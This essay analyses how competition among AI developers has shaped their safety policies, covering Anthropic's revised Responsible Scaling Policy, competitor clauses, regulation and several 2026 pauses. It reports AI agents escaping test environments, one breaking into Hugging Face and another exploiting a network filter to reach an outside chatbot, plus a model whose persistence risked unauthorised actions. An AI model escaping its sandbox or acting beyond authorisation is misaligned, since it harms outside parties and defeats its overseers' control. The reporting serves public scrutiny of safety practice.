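Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old rule was also distorting the company's judgement. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not neutral, but his account does not especially flatter the company. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced a long pause, and he saw little public benefit in Anthropic pausing alone. He described enormous pressure to conclude that a model lacked the dangerous ability or that the safeguards would be good enough. He did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

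Suppose the evidence leaves a 50 percent chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The company loses little by assuming it has if that only means writing an extra report. But if it means stopping for two years while competitors continue, the staff will look very hard for reasons to think the model falls short. Boeing faced a similar temptation when deciding how to describe MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, because its contract with Southwest penalised Boeing if pilots needed new simulator training.

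Anthropic's own log supports part of this account. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case about the risk of sabotage, and it published a report on sabotage anyway. At the higher thresholds, an equally uncertain judgement could have stopped the company's work.

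The same entry also fits a less charitable explanation, that Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to become burdensome. Karnofsky reported that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Both explanations could be right, since a rule distorts judgement most when its heaviest burdens are close.

Anthropic relieved the pressure by removing the requirement to pause. It could instead have let someone who would not be hurt by a pause decide whether a model's safety was adequate. The new policy takes a small step in that direction by providing for outside reviews of the company's risk reports, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, still make the decision. It requires an outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and its public version omits important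 information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, asks for one.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The 2023 policy always allowed Anthropic's board to amend it, though the company told readers to expect mostly incremental changes. Employees often described the promise as firmer. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's collection of reactions, includes an account from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. He recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic staff told him that the policy tied them to the mast, like Ulysses. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once rebuked a sceptic by saying that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He has since explained that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move.

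The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had benefited from the stronger impression, using it to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed some of this but agreed that the early text and many staff members had given "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the new version reflects. He called that poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

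Thomas also disclosed that staff could read early discussions of something like the new system from January 2025. Two months later, Anthropic was still describing its existing policy as a public commitment. A company can reasonably explore a change before announcing it, but people who took jobs at Anthropic or defended it in 2025 might have wanted to know that it was doing so.

Anthropic's record only partly fits the claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, that whenever they promise to do something safe and expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards, which include software that screens conversations for help with biological and chemical weapons, and it switched them on while still unsure whether its models needed them. It kept this part of its promise at what it called a reasonable cost, but it withdrew the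 part that might have made it stop development.

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for having made the promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI reached a similar view after considering two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, or kept it and used the exception for careless competitors, which would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little risk. Williams and Freund preferred an open withdrawal to either, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

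If they are right about that, the revision removed less protection than the headlines suggested, because competition had already made the promise hollow. A more concrete loss was security against theft by hostile states, which the old policy would have required at a higher danger level and which Anthropic now only recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund also worried that other developers would weaken their own promises without copying Anthropic's new risk reports, which cover some models used only internally.

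### When Anthropic must now delay

The current text is version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest one listed by Anthropic (2026) on December 2. Its appendix on competitors sets out what the company will do in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor soon will | To make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
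| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

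The duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, and the bar is very high. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. In July Anthropic clarified that AI which merely keeps progress steady does not count, even if progress would have halved in speed without it. The company reasoned that progress would then probably continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. The duties to delay may therefore begin later.

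A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon may fall well short of that bar. Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections on such models whatever its rivals do, but it does not promise to hold a model back if those protections prove insufficient.

The appendix's duty to delay does not cover the situation that people who worry about races fear most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model that it cannot yet show to be safe. Four competitors will have similar models within months, but only three can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it lacks a clear lead and one of its competitors is careless. If that company closed down, the duty would apply. A single careless competitor, if it is a serious one, can therefore free Anthropic from having to wait, even when every other company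 is behaving well.

Anthropic's standard of proof makes the duty rarer still. Even if it were 90 percent sure of each of the four companies, and its judgements were independent, it would be only about 66 percent sure of all four (0.9⁴). In Choi and colleagues' kind of race, a company may have good reason to wait on weaker evidence than that. In the earlier example, each company earned $10 million if both waited and $4 million if neither did, while a company that released alone earned $8 million and left its rival with $2 million. If *p* is the chance that the rival waits, waiting pays better when

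10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above one half. A promise that takes effect only on strong evidence does nothing for a company that is 60 or 70 percent sure of its rival, although waiting would already be in its interest.

Anthropic can still pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company delayed its next model that November. Anthropic's commitments did not require this delay.

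The policy also lets Anthropic go ahead with a dangerous model partly because other companies' models already pose much of the same risk, an argument the 2023 footnote ruled out. If it does, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how that affected its decision and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. These steps make the argument more embarrassing to use and easier to criticise, but Anthropic can still use it.

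Anthropic has so far met some of the non-binding goals that replaced its old promise. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that by October 6, almost three months early, the company had built a system for attacking its own safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays to find weaknesses, and the company had been only moderately confident of reaching it. This is useful safety work, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

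The appendix is also unusually good evidence about motive. We have to guess what Google and OpenAI would have done without a rival, but Anthropic has written down how competition would affect its decision. If it had a clear lead, it would delay a highly capable model until it could make the case for safety, but it might not if a careless rival were close. Anthropic's case is therefore stronger than most on the fourth link, whether the threat was the reason. The evidence for the other links is weaker. The threat was still in the future, Anthropic did not bring forward any known launch, and it kept the safeguards it already had. It weakened a step it had promised to take later.

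### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google

A few months after Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, Google and OpenAI also made their promises depend on other companies. Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some protections do society much less good unless all relevant developers adopt them. It described these protections as recommendations to the industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

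OpenAI added its clause two months later, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The clause says OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. According to Fortune (2025), critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread political disinformation.

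| Policy | What allows the company to do less | What it must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe | Consult governments and, where possible, explain itself publicly |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A competitor passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
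| Google, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | No special procedure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change, announce it, judge that it adds little risk and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has no clear lead, and at least one close competitor cannot show that it is careful | Compare itself with competitors and, if that comparison is central, get the board's and the trust's approval |

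OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's current one because it applies only after a competitor has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic could act on the expectation that a competitor will. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than that competitor, which limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, although perhaps not by much. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests and the competitor's stopped 60 percent, OpenAI could drop to 65 percent and still be more protective.

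The requirement that an adjustment add little overall risk is weaker than it sounds. A second dangerous model often adds little risk, but two models can fail in different ways, so a criminal who fails with one may succeed with the other. Each developer can also apply the test separately. Five companies could each pass by adding a little risk, yet together they may add a lot.

OpenAI may not keep this wording. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because an upcoming model might have a critical level of hacking ability and another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Events inside a company, and not only a competitor's launch, can therefore change its safety rules, and not always in the direction that competition would push them.

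### Promises made to governments

A promise to a government might last longer than one a company makes to itself. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting the files that contain them, and reporting publicly on their abilities and limits. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to grade all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little above half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model files, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

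Because the method counts only public evidence, a zero can mean that a company has poor security or that it has good security and does not disclose it. The scores are therefore better evidence of how open a company is than of how careful it is. They also do not show whether a company rushes its safety work. OpenAI, which had the highest score, compressed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risk into one week. Competition alone does not explain the scores either, since several of the other signatories were not trying to build the most capable models.

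At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more signed later. Twelve companies now have one. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic signed this, so its 2026 statement that it cannot commit unilaterally to such a standard is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. Anthropic could answer that each company sets its own thresholds and may revise them, but if that is right, the Seoul promise was never very binding on any company.

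The best-known late report came from Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published the model card, its equivalent of OpenAI's system cards, about three weeks later. Google said the model was still experimental. It had used the same label for Bard two years earlier, and both times the label allowed it to release a product before a step that would normally come first. Google may have completed the safety tests before the launch and only been slow to write them up. Even so, the delay meant that outsiders could not object to the tests until people were already using the model. There is no good public evidence that a particular competitor caused the delay.

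### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Voluntary AI commitments are only a few years old, but the chemical industry has tried something similar for decades. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of rules on pollution, safety and openness that every member had to adopt. In the program's early years, the association did not publish how well each company complied or expel companies that fell short.

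Andrew King, who later tested Christensen's theory, studied the programme with Michael Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the government, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. The data covered more than 3,000 factories and ran until 1996.

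The companies that joined were dirtier than average for their industries, and after joining they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want its good name but intend to do little to earn it. If a member gets the same public credit whether it spends $5 million on cleaner equipment or nothing, it does better by spending nothing. The programme may even make matters worse if regulators and neighbours watch members less closely.

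Members had chosen to join, so they may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this and found a worse result, with members' plants polluting about 16 percent more than comparable plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that membership reduced accidents by more than half. Self-regulation seems to have worked where companies had their own reasons to be careful, since an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and make the news, whereas gradual pollution mostly harms other people and is easier to overlook.

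AI developers have a commercial reason to prevent some risks. A chatbot that insults customers loses its maker sales, so a voluntary promise to prevent that is fairly believable. A small added chance of a catastrophe years from now has little effect on the developer today, and much of the damage would fall on others. By analogy with Responsible Care, promises about that kind of risk deserve the least trust unless somebody can check whether they are kept and punish violations. The analogy is limited because a few AI companies under constant scrutiny are easier to monitor than 3,000 factories, and people noticed Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise the same day.

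### What the law now requires

Governments have now turned parts of these promises into law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, so a company that repeated Google's three-week delay would probably break the law. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban.

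These state laws mostly let developers decide what their frameworks contain. A developer that wants to drop a promise can amend the document, publish the change and the reasons for it, and then do what the old version prohibited. Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legally required document. Anthropic meets the statutes through a separate compliance framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework for the California and European rules and left the practices that go beyond them in its Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause.

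California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. ChatGPT's expected revenue for 2025 averages about $1.1 million an hour, so a company that gained even one day on a rival could make far more than the fine. Bad publicity and lawsuits would probably deter it more.

The European Union's rules go further. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign the code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, by criteria they wrote down beforehand. That is close to the promise Anthropic withdrew, and it applies even if a competitor is careless. Fines under the Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The weakness is again that developers write their own criteria, so a company under pressure might set them loosely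 enough at the start that it never has to break them.

The new laws therefore give companies more reason not to skip a report or lie in one, but they only partly remove the reward for being first with a dangerous model. They may also help indirectly, by letting companies see one another's safety work. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors depends on evidence that they are careful, and compulsory reports could provide it. The reports could also give OpenAI the evidence of a careless competitor that it would need before relaxing its own requirements.

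## When developers held back despite their rivals

AI developers have also delayed releases and stopped training when a competitor could have used the time to get ahead. Anthropic did so in 2022 and twice in 2026, and OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. These cases are evidence against the claim that fear of being displaced makes developers cut safety corners, though how strong that evidence is depends on what each company gave up and how close its rivals were.

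### Claude in 2022 and Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, the company wrote that it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It did not want to speed up the rest of the field and was wary of demonstrating what the newest models could do.

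When Anthropic held Claude back, it was a small company with no product to protect, and nobody else had a popular chatbot. It had a chance to be first, and ChatGPT's success soon showed how valuable that was. Claude went on sale in March 2023, the month Google released Bard. Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That fits its original reason for waiting, which was to avoid setting off a race, because the race had already begun. But Anthropic's restraint, like Google's, ended within four months of a rival's success. The case shows a developer passing up the chance to be first, but it is much weaker evidence about how a developer behaves under threat.

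The threat was closer in 2026. According to Axios, Anthropic revealed on April 7 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave the preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Amodei wrote in June that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

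The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put Mythos's skill at exploiting software flaws about seven months ahead of the trend, though it found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. Nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. With a seven-month lead, it could wait that long without much risk of losing its place. A careless release might also have hurt Anthropic's own business customers, many of which run the kind of software Mythos could attack.

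### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On August 7 it decided that an unreleased model called Astra might have a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing development at that level (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). So in this case, a company facing competition did roughly what its written policy required.

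OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of its new safeguards, would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

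OpenAI's competitive position makes its pause more impressive than Anthropic's restraint in 2022. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had said four days before the announcement that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers because of the pause, though. On September 1, it confirmed Astra's critical rating in *Path to Astra* and set out the safeguards for releasing it. By September 11, people were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that is short of computing power loses less by pausing a training run, because it can use some of the same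 chips to serve customers.

OpenAI was also fixing a gap in its earlier precautions: it acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Stopping to fix that after the agents had attacked outsiders was better than carrying on, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had been careful before July. The public evidence also doesn't show that competition caused the gap.

The second pause followed a much smaller incident. On September 20 an agent assigned to look up information found and used a weakness in its network filter to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, testing them, and running them with tools, and abandoned the training run in which the escape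 had happened. ChatGPT and the service for software developers kept working. OpenAI had resumed training by October 24, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On September 28, with that training still on hold, OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised.

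OpenAI's 2026 delay was nearly the reverse of its decision on GPT-4o in 2024, when it kept the launch date and squeezed the tests into a week. OpenAI still had strong rivals in 2026, so competition alone can't explain both decisions. After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies, and the whole industry had come under scrutiny. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI announced the delay.

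OpenAI also had less reason to fear that Anthropic would use the time to pull ahead. Earlier in September Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. 北京商报 adds that after Anthropic's own models reached outside systems during tests, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. In Choi and colleagues' model, a company that expects its rival to wait does better by waiting too. The two companies may have been responding to each other in that way, or they may have had similar accidents in the same summer.

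### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's files against theft and to make the model's behaviour more reliable. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

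Anthropic had paused the launch of new models but kept its existing ones on sale. More than 100 technical employees moved from teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

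Anthropic was in a strong position. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier in the largest initial public offering on record. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, though many things move a share price.

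Anthropic's announced six-week pause in pretraining is the best example of a developer adding a precaution nobody had forced on it, because no accident came first. It is unclear, though, whether the pause delayed any pretraining the company had planned. In the discussion under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic's schedule from before the decision would settle this.

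Even a real delay may not postpone the danger by much. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In its model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, or roughly 5 to 7 percent of the six-week delay, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and current models can keep finding better training methods in December, and the January run can use whatever they find.

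The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to each new frontier model and interrupts the process of using one model to help build the next. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a pause's length is not a reliable measure of its value, and that a company can give up six weeks of one activity and fall only slightly behind.

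### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial rivalry can cause a race to the bottom, but argues that it can also spread good practices, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works through hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Other developers can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

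Recruits could plausibly pressure developers, who compete for a small number of skilled researchers. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left when it announced its August pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, competition for staff gave OpenAI a reason to slow down despite the pressure to move quickly to win customers.

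But what recruits say can also be misleading. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates will praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. A rival would then copy a practice that had little to do with why people chose Anthropic and might not make AI safer.

A recent case partly tests whether developers copy a rival's safety practices. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI soon followed, starting a pilot on November 16 with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access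 Altman had promised. The White House had also urged the whole industry to take similar steps, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government as much as to Anthropic.

Copying can also weaken safety, because developers can imitate a rival's exceptions as easily as its safeguards. Google and OpenAI added competitor clauses to their safety frameworks within six months of Anthropic widening its own clause, though nobody has shown that they took the idea from Anthropic.

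### Which risks buyers notice

A more optimistic argument relies on customers instead of staff. Rinehart (2026) makes it in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, published in April 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Rinehart argues that pressure to release new models has given developers strong reasons to build better alignment tools. One such tool is Petri, an AI program that holds realistic conversations with another model and tries to draw out deception, sabotage or misuse. A third model scores the results. By this measure, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI became much better behaved during 2025, even as they grew more capable.

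The improvement is encouraging, but competition may not have caused it. A monopolist would also want a model that follows instructions. Elon Musk's company xAI faces the same competitors, but Rinehart calls it "a different story altogether". Developers who use a test as a target may also improve the score more than the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Rinehart warns that the trend may not hold for much more capable models, and three months after the article appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

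Customers have good reason to reward alignment they can see. A business notices when a model lies about finishing a task or deletes the wrong files, and it can switch to another supplier. But the July attack harmed Hugging Face and the other targets, which had not set the agents to work. OpenAI's customers could not have noticed the problem beforehand because it arose during an internal test.

Buyers may sometimes prefer the more dangerous product. GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence is an example, since people who pay for an agent want it to keep trying. Suppose a more persistent agent finishes 95 percent of its tasks instead of 90, but breaks into a stranger's computer once per 100,000 tasks. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks gets 50 more of them done, with about a 1 percent chance of causing a break-in that harms someone else. Most customers would accept that risk. If customers together gave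 the agent 10 million tasks a day, it would cause 100 break-ins a day.

Competition for customers therefore seems likely to make AI more obedient and dependable, but it seems much less likely to protect people who never bought it. Recruits may care more about those people than buyers do, which makes hiring the more promising part of Amodei's argument. But recruits can react only to risks they know about, and a company can hide its internal test results from people who don't yet work there.

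### Whether only a leader can afford restraint

Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, because it can pull the others along with more force, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also race to the top, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low to make the tradeoff worthwhile. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this in a footnote but thinks the effect would be weaker.

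The leading developer probably also risks the least by holding back. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would halve a three-month lead, but would put a company with a one-month lead behind its rival. This matches the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic's restraint over Mythos and its November delay both fit that pattern. OpenAI's August pause fits less well, because OpenAI had no obvious lead over Anthropic.

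Amodei answers that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points" to follow its mission. The delayed release of the first Claude is a believable example, since ChatGPT won users that Claude might have attracted had it come out earlier. But such sacrifices are hard to measure because nobody knows what the company would have earned otherwise. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when it had a choice.

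### Asking the government to slow everyone down

If holding back alone puts a company at a disadvantage, a sincere developer might ask for a rule that binds every developer. Employees of AI companies made such a request in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which had more than 1,100 signatures at first and 1,224 by the time Zvi reproduced it. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

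OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The AI Daily Brief collected the main criticisms, which included accusations of naivety about China and of regulatory capture, where companies use regulation to serve themselves. Critics also complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves.

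The last complaint is partly justified. The letter says that competitive pressure makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, yet Altman said that same week that the Hugging Face incident had already forced OpenAI to pause training. But the pause was short and partial. It shows that a company can stop for a few weeks to fix its safeguards, but it doesn't show that a company could stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

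Amodei proposed a plan for carrying out the letter's request in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gives two reasons why he changed his mind about a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of badly behaved agents might do. He proposed evaluators inside each company, then common limits among developers in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. The November essay added a proposal for legislation that would let the government block dangerous training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

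A company that sincerely feared a race would make these proposals, but a company could also make them out of commercial interest. In Choi and colleagues' model, both companies earn more when both wait, so a company that cared only about profit would welcome a rule that made both wait. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which is one reason Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. He also promises that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would reassure a company afraid of a race, but it would also suit a leading company that wanted to stay ahead.

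The terms of a proposal are better evidence of motive than the request itself. The proposed waiting period seems to weigh most on whoever has the strongest model, whereas a company that mainly wanted to protect its business would favour rules that burden newcomers and preserve the current ranking. In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI likewise describes its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. Anthropic has so far adopted a 14-day wait on its own, as an experiment, and proposes 60 to 90 days if its rivals must wait too.
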